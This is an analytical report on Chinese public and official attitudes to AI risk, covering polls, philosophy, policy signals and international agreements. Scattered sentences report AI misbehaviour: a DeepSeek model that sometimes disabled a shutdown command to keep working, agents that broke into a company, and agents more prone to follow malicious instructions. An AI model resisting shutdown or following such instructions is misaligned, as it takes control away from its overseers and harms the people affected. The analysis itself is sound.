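While Chinese officials, executives and scientists have argued over Western warnings about AI, the wider public seems fairly relaxed. Pollsters regularly find it among the most enthusiastic about AI in the world. Some writers trace this to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas about people's place in nature. However, most polls cover only AI's benefits in general, and people who welcome a technology can still fear what it might do at its worst.

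### The international polls

The best-known figures come from the market research company Ipsos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* (Qian) reports that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of Americans. A year later, Ipsos (2026) found that AI excited 83 per cent of Chinese respondents. The Slovene article *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, which relays a CNN report, gives an American figure of 33 per cent.

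A larger study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, published in 2025, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. DT Next's *Tech Optimism* reports the study's result on whether people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The public relations firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025 for its *Flash Poll* (2025).

| Poll | Statement | China | United States |
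|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, spring 2025 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Edelman, October 2025 | I trust AI | 87% | 32% |
| Edelman, October 2025 | I embrace the growing use of AI | 54% | 17% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products excite me | 83% | 33% |

The gap between the two countries is at least 34 points on every question, so wording is very unlikely to explain it. But wording does affect the Chinese figure. Agreement was about 16 points lower when the question mentioned "risks" instead of "drawbacks", although the samples also differed.

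Chinese respondents had more doubts when Ipsos asked about actual use. In 2026, 79 per cent said they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets Ipsos compared. This is compatible with Edelman's 87 per cent, because Edelman counted anyone who chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale, and a person can trust AI in general without believing every answer.

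The samples probably make public opinion of AI look slightly more favorable than it is. The AI Index warns that online surveys like the Melbourne study can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. The Melbourne researchers say the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. Those controls help, but they can't supply the opinions of people the survey didn't reach, such as farmers who never saw the questionnaire.

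Pollsters also leave out some questions in China. Edelman asked people in the other four countries, but not in China, whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI. The AI Index's chart of trust in governments to regulate AI has no Chinese figure either.

### Polls about extinction and a pause

Two smaller surveys come much closer to the subject of catastrophe. Zeng Yi's research group ran the first within days of the March 2023 pause letter. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports anonymous online answers from 566 people:

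| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.4% |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.7% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.6% |
| Do not believe a pause would work | 29.5% |

Supporters gave reasons that Western signatories would recognise. They worried that nobody could explain how large models work, that people might lose control of them or misuse them, and that AI might enslave or destroy humanity. Some opponents thought the benefits outweighed the risks, while others thought nobody would really stop. A few thought large models were too weak to be worth fearing.

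The respondents agreed much more about regulation. Nearly 91 per cent wanted every large model used in social services to follow a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Among people who worked on large models, 46 per cent opposed the pause, but 81 per cent supported the framework. Of the same respondents, 86 per cent expected large models to have a positive effect on society. This is good evidence that people can be optimistic about AI and still want strict rules.

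The survey is poor evidence about the Chinese public. About 85 per cent of respondents had already used large AI models or products based on them, at a time when most people in China had barely heard of such models. Zeng had also signed the letter, according to MIRI, and people who follow his work may have been more likely to respond.

A year later, Corvino and Li polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Their 2024 paper in *Survey* compared the students' answers with those of American adults in earlier polls.

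| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% think extinction very or somewhat likely |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| Little or no worry about AI's effects on daily life | 49% | 72% |

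The students were clearly less worried than the Americans about AI causing extinction, but they may have been more worried about its effects on daily life, which doesn't fit the idea that people in China are unworried about AI. Both groups ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When the students chose the AI risk that concerned them most, 27 per cent picked surveillance and loss of privacy, the most common answer, followed by existential risk.

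Students at China's two most selective universities are an odd group to compare with all American adults, and the polls were worded differently. The students also had to give their WeChat IDs to collect a payment of 3 to 20 yuan, so some may have held back opinions that could get them into trouble. Corvino and Li thought this mattered most for the two questions with political implications. Answers to both matched government policy: 85 per cent wanted the state to regulate AI, and 61 per cent doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation between China and the United States. Caution needn't explain the first result, because large majorities of Americans also wanted regulation in two of the three polls that Corvino and Li cite.

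Both surveys are now old. They were conducted before OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July 2026 and before Xi warned about loss of control.

### Media, censorship and everyday worries

Chinese media give people many reasons to be optimistic about AI. When ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 alarmed Hollywood in early 2026, Chinese social media users celebrated the praise it was getting overseas under a leading hashtag. The film director Jia Zhangke made a short film with it and wrote that he wasn't worried about technology replacing cinema. Feng Ji, who founded a leading video game company, was more uneasy and warned of problems for intellectual property law.

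Censors remove some of the bad news about AI. DT Next reports that crashes involving self-driving cars attracted wide attention online before posts about them disappeared, and that state media compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. China also has no independent trade unions, while Western unions are among the loudest critics of AI. Censorship weakens the evidence because it hides some of the worry that exists and may also make people less worried, since they hear about fewer accidents.

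But the censors don't treat every danger alike. China Daily has published Zeng's case for slowing superintelligence, and state television has discussed TC260's framework at length. An abstract danger to humanity may be easier to publish than a recent crash, which involves a manufacturer, a local regulator and angry relatives. SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) asks how far the Chinese state would share a gloomy view of existential risks (生存风险) with the public. On AI, the state has shared more than one might expect, mostly in technical documents and speeches.

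Protection from AI's everyday harms is uneven too. A news article quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026) describes a feminist group that found tutorials for sexually explicit deepfakes circulating openly on Chinese social media. The group said its attempts to report the images failed. The article also mentions official concern about jobs and mental health. The rules on AI companions suggest that regulators take emotional dependence and harm to children seriously, though they are better evidence of officials' priorities than of parents'.

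Polls about jobs seem to contradict each other. The South China Morning Post reported in May 2026 on a University College London survey in which less than 10 per cent of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find work. Weeks later, S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reported that about half of internet users in China thought AI might replace their jobs, roughly the same share as in the United States. The polls could both be right if some people expect to lose their present job to AI but find another. Worry also varies with income. In Edelman's poll, 36 per cent of the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents expected generative AI to leave people like them behind, compared with 21 per cent of the richest quarter.

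Zilan Qian thinks foreigners misread this mixture. Her essay, first published in Asterisk, goes back to the 1990s, when the state exposed its factories to the market under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In one Shenyang district, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of work by the late 1990s. Qian argues that Chinese society learned to treat such upheavals as inevitable and came to believe that only one response to them was permissible, and that pollsters record this response as enthusiasm.

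Her theory explains well why someone would use a tool every day without trusting it. It would be more convincing if older people, who remember the layoffs, answered differently from the young. But Edelman found that 88 per cent of Chinese adults under 35 trusted AI, as did 86 per cent of those aged 55 or over. In Britain the figures were 59 and 18 per cent. Parents may have passed the lesson on, or the older people who answer online polls may not be the ones who lost their jobs.

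### Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist accounts

Bing Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, has made the best-known case that philosophy matters. She edited *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a book of essays on AI by Chinese philosophers, and found them less alarmed than many Western thinkers. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who think of humanity as the master of nature will see a more intelligent machine as a usurper.
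2. Confucian and Daoist thought places people alongside heaven and earth, as one part of a larger order.
3. The *Book of Changes*, a classic for both schools, treats constant change as normal, so an uncertain future is less frightening.
4. Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists all look for the source of trouble in people's own conduct, so the right response to a dangerous technology begins with self-restraint.

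This argument could explain why a Chinese philosopher feels less offended by the idea of superintelligence. It doesn't make superintelligence any safer, since a machine can kill people whether or not they think of themselves as masters of nature. The argument's fourth step may even support a slowdown, because self-restraint could mean not building superintelligence.

In Confucian ethics, people become fully human through their relationships, such as those between parent and child, and each relationship carries duties. The role a machine plays therefore matters more than whether it is conscious. A son can welcome a robot that lifts his elderly father out of bed, but he fails in his duty if he leaves all the care to it. This view gives people a good reason to worry about dependence and loneliness, but it offers little guidance on an AI that resists being switched off. The computer scientist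 Zhu Songchun applies Confucian language to engineering. His phrase about giving machines a heart echoes the 11th-century philosopher Zhang Zai, who wanted to "establish a heart" for heaven and earth.

Daoists value acting in accordance with nature and distrust forcing things. Writers can cite this to support a harmonious view of AI, but one of the oldest Chinese warnings about technology is also Daoist. In the *Zhuangzi*, an old gardener who waters his plants from a jar refuses a labour-saving device for drawing water because, he says, people who use cunning machines end up with cunning hearts.

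A Buddhist argument starts from the teaching that nobody has a permanent self and that suffering comes from craving, hatred and delusion. On this view, a machine that craves nothing has no motive to dominate anyone, so the danger comes from the greed of the people who build it. But an AI trained to complete a task may resist being switched off even if it craves nothing, because it can't finish the task otherwise.

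Zeng Yi draws on ideas of harmony but makes an unusual proposal to give AI a sense of self, then the ability to understand other minds, then empathy and concern for others. He argues that today's AI processes information without any understanding of itself or others, so rules imposed from outside can produce only outward good behaviour. He hopes for a "symbiotic society" in which people and AI adapt to each other. The obvious risk is that a machine with a sense of self might start to care about its own survival before it cares about anyone else's.

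Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the decisive danger would come from a machine that can reflect on its own rules and rewrite them, because it would then be an independent subject and no longer a tool. He also thinks making such a machine resemble people would increase the danger, since human desires are the source of conflict. Zhao and Zeng both know the Chinese classics well, but they disagree about whether a safe machine should have a self.

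### The party's "human subjectivity"

The Communist Party's philosophical vocabulary includes *zhutixing* (主体性), "subjectivity", which in Chinese Marxist writing means people's capacity to judge and shape the world instead of being passively shaped by it. Arcesati writes in DigiChina's forum that this idea is part of the wider definition of human control in the theory journal essay published the day before Xi's WAIC speech. She contrasts this definition with the Western focus on existential risk from superintelligence.

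The wider definition covers cases that a narrow one leaves out. Suppose a city's officials follow an AI system's recommendations on every school, road and hospital for ten years. The system always obeys them, and they can switch it off at any time, but by the end of the ten years none of them can plan a hospital without it. An engineer might say people are still in control, while someone who cares about subjectivity would say they have gradually lost control.

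The definition also covers a machine that takes power by force, since people would lose their judgment and power then too. But it could draw attention towards education and culture and away from testing models. And it doesn't fit Song's argument very well. She says Chinese tradition doesn't put people at the centre, but the party wants to keep them there. Xi took that position at WAIC when he called AI a tool.

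### Culture and its rivals

Comparing neighbouring countries is a rough way to test the cultural explanation. The table combines the excitement figures from Ipsos with an index from Edelman (2026), which averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations.

| Country | Excited about AI, 2026 | Trust in institutions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 80 |
| India | 79% | 74 |
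| Thailand | 77% | 65 |
| Indonesia | 76% | 73 |
| South Korea | 74% | 46 |
| Malaysia | 71% | 71 |
| United States | 33% | 47 |

Indians and Indonesians are nearly as excited about AI as people in China, though very few of them grew up with Confucianism. Whatever makes them enthusiastic could make people in China enthusiastic too. Japan has a long Confucian and Buddhist history, but the AI Index reports that very few respondents there were extremely excited about AI companions in a survey by Ipsos and Google. One would expect more of them to be if Eastern philosophy made people comfortable with machines. Extreme excitement about AI companions was most common in countries including Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates.

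Trust in institutions fits most of the table better. The Slovene article also cites an Edelman poll in which 86 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. A 22-year-old business student in Beijing told CNN that the government was fully capable of managing AI's risks, and the analyst Lian Jye Su said people expect it to step in if something goes seriously wrong. People who think this way may be calm because they expect the government to deal with the danger, so a disaster it failed to prevent could quickly change their minds. But trust doesn't explain South Korea, where people trust institutions about as little as Americans do and are still excited about AI. Respondents in China are also most likely to answer cautiously when the question is about the government.

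Economic growth is another plausible explanation. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) suggests that people are used to rapid change, and also credits practical benefits and stronger legal safeguards. *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) starts with the different economic outlooks and job prospects of young people in the two countries. This explanation would also fit South Korea, which grew rich within a lifetime. But in China, enthusiasm for AI has remained very high while the economic mood has worsened. The share of people who expect the next generation to be better off fell by 13 points in a year, according to Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026). This may be because decades of improvement shape attitudes to technology more than one bad year does.

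Everyday experience with AI probably matters too. In a Morgan Stanley survey cited by CNN, 80 per cent of Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, compared with 54 per cent in the United States. In the four other countries of its 2025 poll, Edelman found that people who had found AI helpful for understanding complex ideas were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust it than people who noticed no effect. Some of that gap must exist because people who already trust AI use it more. People who use AI also learn mainly about the dangers they can see. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years knows that it invents facts, but has learned nothing about whether a later model could help make a pathogen. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, has warned that users tend to underestimate the safety risks, according to the World Internet Conference.

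The views of Chinese scientists who fear catastrophe are the hardest to explain by culture. Yao fears deceptive models, which are also a central worry of Western alignment researchers. Zeng has spent years writing about harmony between people and machines, yet MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". His philosophy may well have influenced the remedy he proposes, but it hasn't made him less afraid.

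## How seriously does China take catastrophic AI risk?

Public opinion is a poor guide to how seriously the Chinese state takes catastrophic AI risk, because officials and companies decide which models to build and how to test them. Western analysts have argued since 2023 about how seriously those officials and companies take the risk. They mostly read the same speeches and frameworks, so much of their disagreement is about how much to trust these sources.

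### How the argument has changed

In 2023, Western skeptics usually doubted that Beijing was interested in AI safety at all. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Joe Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that American officials pushed to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda and at first got a "cold shoulder" from Chinese officials, who resented export controls. The Chinese later agreed, he says, because the world expected the two powers to show leadership and they saw little downside. The roles reversed after Donald Trump took office, when J. D. Vance and other senior officials mocked the idea. Gewirtz thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos changed the administration's mind in the spring of 2026.

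By the time Xi spoke of loss of control over AI that July, few people could deny that some in Beijing had thought about it. People were now debating whether anyone with power would act.

Forecasters have generally either expected new laws and institutions too soon or wrongly expected Beijing to stay uninterested. According to AI Frontiers, many observers took the Third Plenum's 2024 call for AI oversight systems as a hint that China would soon have its own institute to test frontier models. China instead set up CnAISDA, which mainly talks to foreigners. Singer's 2025 forecast of "imminent regulatory action" was also premature. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that he had very low expectations of a hotline for AI emergencies. By September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, although that doesn't mean it is working yet. Schaefer's July forecast of stricter rules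 on what Chinese companies may release has been more accurate, since the Commerce Ministry proposed its export controls three months later.

Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, now thinks that "Where is China's AI Safety Institute?" was the wrong question, because Beijing was assembling a network of specialised bodies instead. But he finds little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most capable of them, can demand access to other companies' models before release. However many models the network can test, at least one body in it needs the power to block a release.

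### Who believes what

Sheehan and Singer are the best-known proponents of the view that Chinese concern is real and growing. In 2025 they wrote that Beijing weighs development more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice, but that working out specific countermeasures may give substance to talk that had been mostly symbolic. They also expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Concordia's Brian Tse is more confident, at least about experts, and says that those in China and the United States largely agree. Triolo called Xi's July remarks "groundbreaking".

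Others think the concern is real among experts but has little influence on policy. AI Frontiers took this view in 2025, warning readers not to mistake relative progress for a high absolute level of concern. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, attributes the weakness to how power is divided in the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC want control over information and social order, while the state economic planner and the industry ministry want rapid adoption. The people who worry about frontier risk, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and in universities, have far less authority than either group. Companies respond to the same pressures, since a politically sensitive answer is a more immediate threat to a developer's business than a catastrophe. The CAC doesn't fit neatly into one camp, because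 it polices content but also guides TC260's frameworks, and Lee admits that the camps overlap.

Arcesati of MERICS is undecided. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she proposes watching whether speeches like Xi's lead to faster technical safety research or just tighter control of the industry.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees "limited signs" of growing worry in China about cyberattacks and runaway AI. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and officials think self-improving AI is a long way off, because they have fewer chips and are progressing more slowly. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has similarly suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). If Chan is right, official concern should grow as Chinese models improve.

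Faith in the state may also reduce concern. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. Someone who believes this would work can take the danger seriously without worrying much about it. The plan would work on a data centre in Guizhou, but not on a downloaded copy of a Chinese model running in another country, or on a pathogen that somebody had already made with a model's help.

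Others suspect that China's attention to AI safety is motivated by diplomacy or prestige. Xiaomeng Lu left open whether the new attention was strategic or opportunistic, and Thorbecke thinks TC260 clearly had Western audiences in mind when it published its third framework in English. According to Graylin, sceptics in Washington argue that Beijing gives up little with each opening it offers and could gain a good deal, such as the removal of Chinese companies from American blacklists. He thinks they are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to conclude that America should refuse these openings.

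Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's proposal in September 2026 counts against the more suspicious theory that Beijing talks about safety to slow its rivals down. A government whose main aim was to slow American AI would have objected only to the chip controls.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, largely sets intentions aside and urges Americans to assess what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. CNAS complains that Western researchers have given Chinese developers "a free pass" by fixating on American laboratories. It cites an American government test in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

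This is a sensible way to judge an existing model, but intentions matter more for predicting the next one. The test that CNAS cites also dates from September 2025. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a testing start-up that came out of Tsinghua, found a "clear safety improvement" in a new DeepSeek model, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). The model still sometimes disabled a shutdown command to keep working. Sheehan agrees with CNAS that Chinese capabilities matter even if they trail American ones. But CNAS wants a classified American programme to test Chinese models, while he wants to help the Chinese get better at testing their own.

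### Cheap signs and costly signs

A sign of concern is useful evidence only if a government that wasn't concerned would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that China's leaders seriously fear an AI catastrophe. You guess there is a 90 per cent chance that they would give a speech about human control if they did, and an 80 per cent chance if they only wanted to look responsible. Hearing the speech should then raise your estimate from 50 to about 53 per cent. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that they would block a popular model for failing a weapons test if they are afraid, and a 5 per cent chance if they aren't. If they block one, your estimate should rise from 50 to about 86 per cent. If they don't, it should fall only to about 42 per cent, because even a frightened government probably wouldn't do it.

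The numbers are invented, but they show why speeches and joint statements settle so little, and why a missing crackdown doesn't settle the matter either. The main explanations predict different behaviour:

| Sign | If leaders fear catastrophe | If mainly experts do | If the aim is diplomacy or prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Compulsory tests for weapons help and loss of control | Frontier risks stay in guidance | Frontier risks appear mostly in texts for foreigners |
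| Money | State testers with staff and computing power | Small programmes at a few institutes | Conferences |
| Releases | Officials delay or block dangerous models | Some developers hold back by themselves | Models come out on schedule |
| Test results | Regulators demand them | Laboratories publish, companies seldom do | Companies publish the flattering ones |
| Enforcement | Penalties for skipping safety tests | Penalties mainly over content | None that hurts a Chinese company |
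| Private talk | Officials raise the danger themselves | Scientists worry, officials are vague | Interest fades when the foreigners leave |

Voluntary pledges, memberships and English translations require little sacrifice. So does the promise Trump and Xi made to keep humans involved in military AI decisions. Bessent announced it on American television, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping the promise.

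Samm Sacks, who visited Chinese technology companies in the summer of 2026, wrote in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan that some had pulled their AI companions from app stores entirely for fear of breaking the new rules. These rules clearly hurt companies, but they address emotional dependence and self-harm rather than catastrophic risk. They show that Beijing can make companies give up a product when it wants to, which makes the lack of similar rules on weapons harder to excuse.

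NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, relaying The New York Times, confirms that gap but also mentions a draft cybercrime law that would require developers to monitor their models and stop people from using them to write malicious code. Sacks adds that in September the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. That could make companies more careful, although courts can impose liability only after harm has occurred.

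The best evidence that China takes catastrophic AI risk seriously comes from how its companies release their models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent weakened the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, but this is the weakest evidence because Alibaba also has an interest in API revenue. Profit explains less well why Tencent and Moonshot would make their own models worse at hacking. They may have wanted to stay well within the limits of the proposed export ban. In that case the pressure came from the state, as one would expect if leaders were worried about cyberattacks. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, offers another explanation, which is that Beijing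 increasingly sees such skills as strategic assets and doesn't want to give them away.

*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, says that the CAC and the state economic planner have also sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. If either agency ever blocks a model because of its test results, that will be better evidence than any speech that China takes catastrophic risk seriously.

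Published test results are hard to interpret. Concordia counted only five of China's ten leading AI firms as having reported any safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV. That is a much higher share than SemiAnalysis found when it counted individual models, but a firm can be included after reporting on just one of its many models. A firm that publishes nothing may also still be working on safety. Chan says Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might damage reputations they are already struggling to build abroad. Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, says DeepSeek puts much more effort into safety than it announces. His company tests models for a living and wants laboratories to be more open, but his claim counts against the view that Chinese safety work is all for show, since a company doing it for show would publicize it.

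Private conversations give a mixed picture. Sheehan asked people involved in TC260's second framework what its passages on safety meant, and they said the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. After Mythos, he heard that some officials dismissed it as another cyber problem and that others seemed "pretty shook". Private remarks like these are valuable evidence because people are unlikely to admit uncertainty to impress a foreigner. But outsiders hear them from only a handful of people, usually second-hand.

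Judging by most of this record, China's experts still seem more worried than its regulators. The exception is cyberattacks, where this changed in only a few months.

### The May 2026 policy on agents

In May 2026, three agencies issued a short policy on AI agents, which specialists described quite differently. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), a law firm's digest, calls it "rules" and says it brings agents into a systematic regulatory framework. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes it as highly significant because regulators were now treating agents as a separate subject, after years of concentrating on content and filing. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as a set of high-level opinions that follow a familiar "dual-track playbook" of faster development and stronger security.

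Officials justified the AI agent guidelines on grounds of both safety and growth. In a question-and-answer text translated by Sinocism, a CAC official lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks that made the guidelines necessary. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as a way to carry out the AI Plus plan and foster orderly growth. Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) connects them with the target of 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027. Lee gives the 2030 target as 90 per cent.

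The policy has no penalties of its own and delays no product, so in that respect it is weak evidence that China takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. Its audience is stronger evidence. The policy is written as instructions for Chinese developers and officials, which makes diplomacy a poor explanation for it.

Observers who already think Beijing is worried about runaway agents will find support in the policy, as will those who think it cares mainly about growth. A government that feared runaway agents would ask developers to detect and block bad behaviour, but so would one that only wanted everybody to use agents, because customers won't give their bank details to software that does things they didn't ask for. The two governments would act differently only if agents failed their safety tests while adoption was behind schedule, when a worried government would let the 70 per cent target slip.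 The mandatory standard on agent safety could force that choice if it includes serious tests.

### The same test for the United States

China has many binding AI rules, though Trump told CBS in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails", except that whatever Xi says goes. On catastrophic risk in particular, his government's record isn't obviously better than China's.

| Sign | China | United States |
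|---|---|---|
| Binding national rules | No duty to test for weapons risks; export ban on attack tools proposed | No duty to report incidents or dangerous capabilities; bills stalled in Congress |
| Money for state testing | Spread over several institutes, with no central safety body | $15 million a year for the main federal testing agency |
| Restrained releases | Tencent and Moonshot reduced hacking skills | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
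| Published results | Five of ten leading firms in a year | Leading developers publish much more |
| The leader's words | AI must always remain under human control | Doesn't mind guardrails, but won't accept second place |

Delo, the source of the American budget figure, puts the British institute's budget at nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. It also notes that the White House accord AI companies signed in September doesn't require them to notify regulators of safety problems and sets no deadline for reporting. Some American states do have reporting laws.

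American companies take catastrophic AI risk more seriously than their government does. Sheehan thinks light regulation historically left them free to work on voluntary tests for frontier risks, whereas Chinese laboratories put that effort into satisfying the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). If he is right, comparing the two countries' companies understates China's concern, and comparing their leaders' speeches understates American concern.

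Opponents of American AI regulation cite doubts about how seriously China takes AI risk. Sacks often hears that Beijing cares only about protecting the party, and she says this claim is a pretext for blocking safeguards in the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian calls the broader set of such arguments the "but China" bundle. Thorbecke argues that American lawmakers can no longer convincingly use China as an excuse for doing nothing.

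## Where do Chinese and Western positions meet, and what cooperation does that allow?

Governments that doubt each other's motives can still cooperate against a danger that would hurt them both. China and the main Western powers agree on paper about several dangers of AI. They disagree more about who should write the rules, and so far they have done very little together.

### What China proposes

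Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It asks developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to always keep it under human control. It also calls for testing based on risk level and for joint efforts to keep AI away from terrorists and organised criminals, but it doesn't say what should happen when a model fails a test. Much of the rest is about access to AI. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and wants the United Nations to discuss an international body to govern AI.

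Premier Li Qiang presented the longer *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at WAIC in July 2025. Under its point on safety, countries would test for risks, share information about threats, prepare emergency responses and spend more on safety research. These steps are sensible, but the plan doesn't specify any capability that would make a model too dangerous to release. Far more of the plan is about computing infrastructure, data, open source and help for poorer countries.

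Li also proposed WAICO that month, and it started a year later with 29 founding members. Asia Times (2026) reports that 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China at WAIC, which would make 29 including China. Because most frontier developers are in China and the United States, this membership is better suited to spreading AI than to restraining it. The CAC launched an international initiative on AI agents in July 2026, two months after its domestic policy on them.

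Chinese officials want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. MIRI quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Ding's worry is close to Amodei's, but Ding would address it by giving every country a say. Trump rejects that approach, and said at the APEC summit in November 2026 that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

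China risks little by proposing UN rules on AI, since the United States is likely to block any strict ones, and it gains goodwill among countries that want a say in AI governance. China may still be sincere, because the network of AI safety institutes formed without it, which gives it good reason to prefer a forum that can't exclude it.

### What China has signed

| Text | China | United States | EU | UK |
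|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, September 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Many members signed | Signed |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

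The Bletchley Declaration deals most directly with catastrophe. Its signatories, including China, accept that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and single out the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Six months later, China took part in the ministerial meeting in Seoul but didn't sign its statement, which went further towards defining severe risks, such as a model helping someone make chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight.

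The Paris statement is mostly about access to AI and its effects on work and the environment. Britain declined to sign partly because it wanted more on national security, while the American vice president, J. D. Vance, used the summit to attack excessive regulation. China has signed both the text that covers catastrophic risk most and the one that covers it least, so counting its signatures is a poor way to measure its concern about that risk.

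### Issue by issue

The table compares official positions, with companies mentioned where they have gone further than their governments.

| Issue | China | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Voluntary guidance; no compulsory tests | No federal duty to test; leading companies do | Makers of the largest models must assess the risk | State institute tests models |
| Cyberattack | Export ban proposed for attack tools | Some companies restrict their best hacking models | Same duty as for CBRN | State institute tests models |
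| Loss of control | "Always under human control"; guidance on agents | No federal duty; leading companies study it | Same duty as for CBRN | State institute studies it |
| Open weights | Encouraged; licences proposed for top models | Allowed; bans on Chinese models discussed | Allowed; the largest open models keep the main duties | No special rule |
| Outside monitors in companies | Not proposed | Anthropic's idea; no law requires them | Outside evaluators expected in some cases | Institute tests by agreement |
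| Pace of development | No limit; senior scientists reject a slowdown | Trump opposes limits; some companies want them | No limit | No limit |
| Military use | Weapons stay under human control | Humans take part in major decisions, according to Bessent | Left to member states | Humans control nuclear weapons |
| Who sets the rules | The UN | National governments and companies | Its own law | Coalitions of willing countries |

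Chinese and American behaviour is most alike on cyberattacks, because companies in both countries have held back AI hacking capabilities and both governments have power grids that an attack could damage. On loss of control, the positions are similar mainly in wording. All four would accept that people must stay in charge of AI, but only the EU requires companies to examine whether their largest models could escape control. Open weights cause the most practical trouble between the positions, because one Chinese release can make public the capabilities that American companies have held back.

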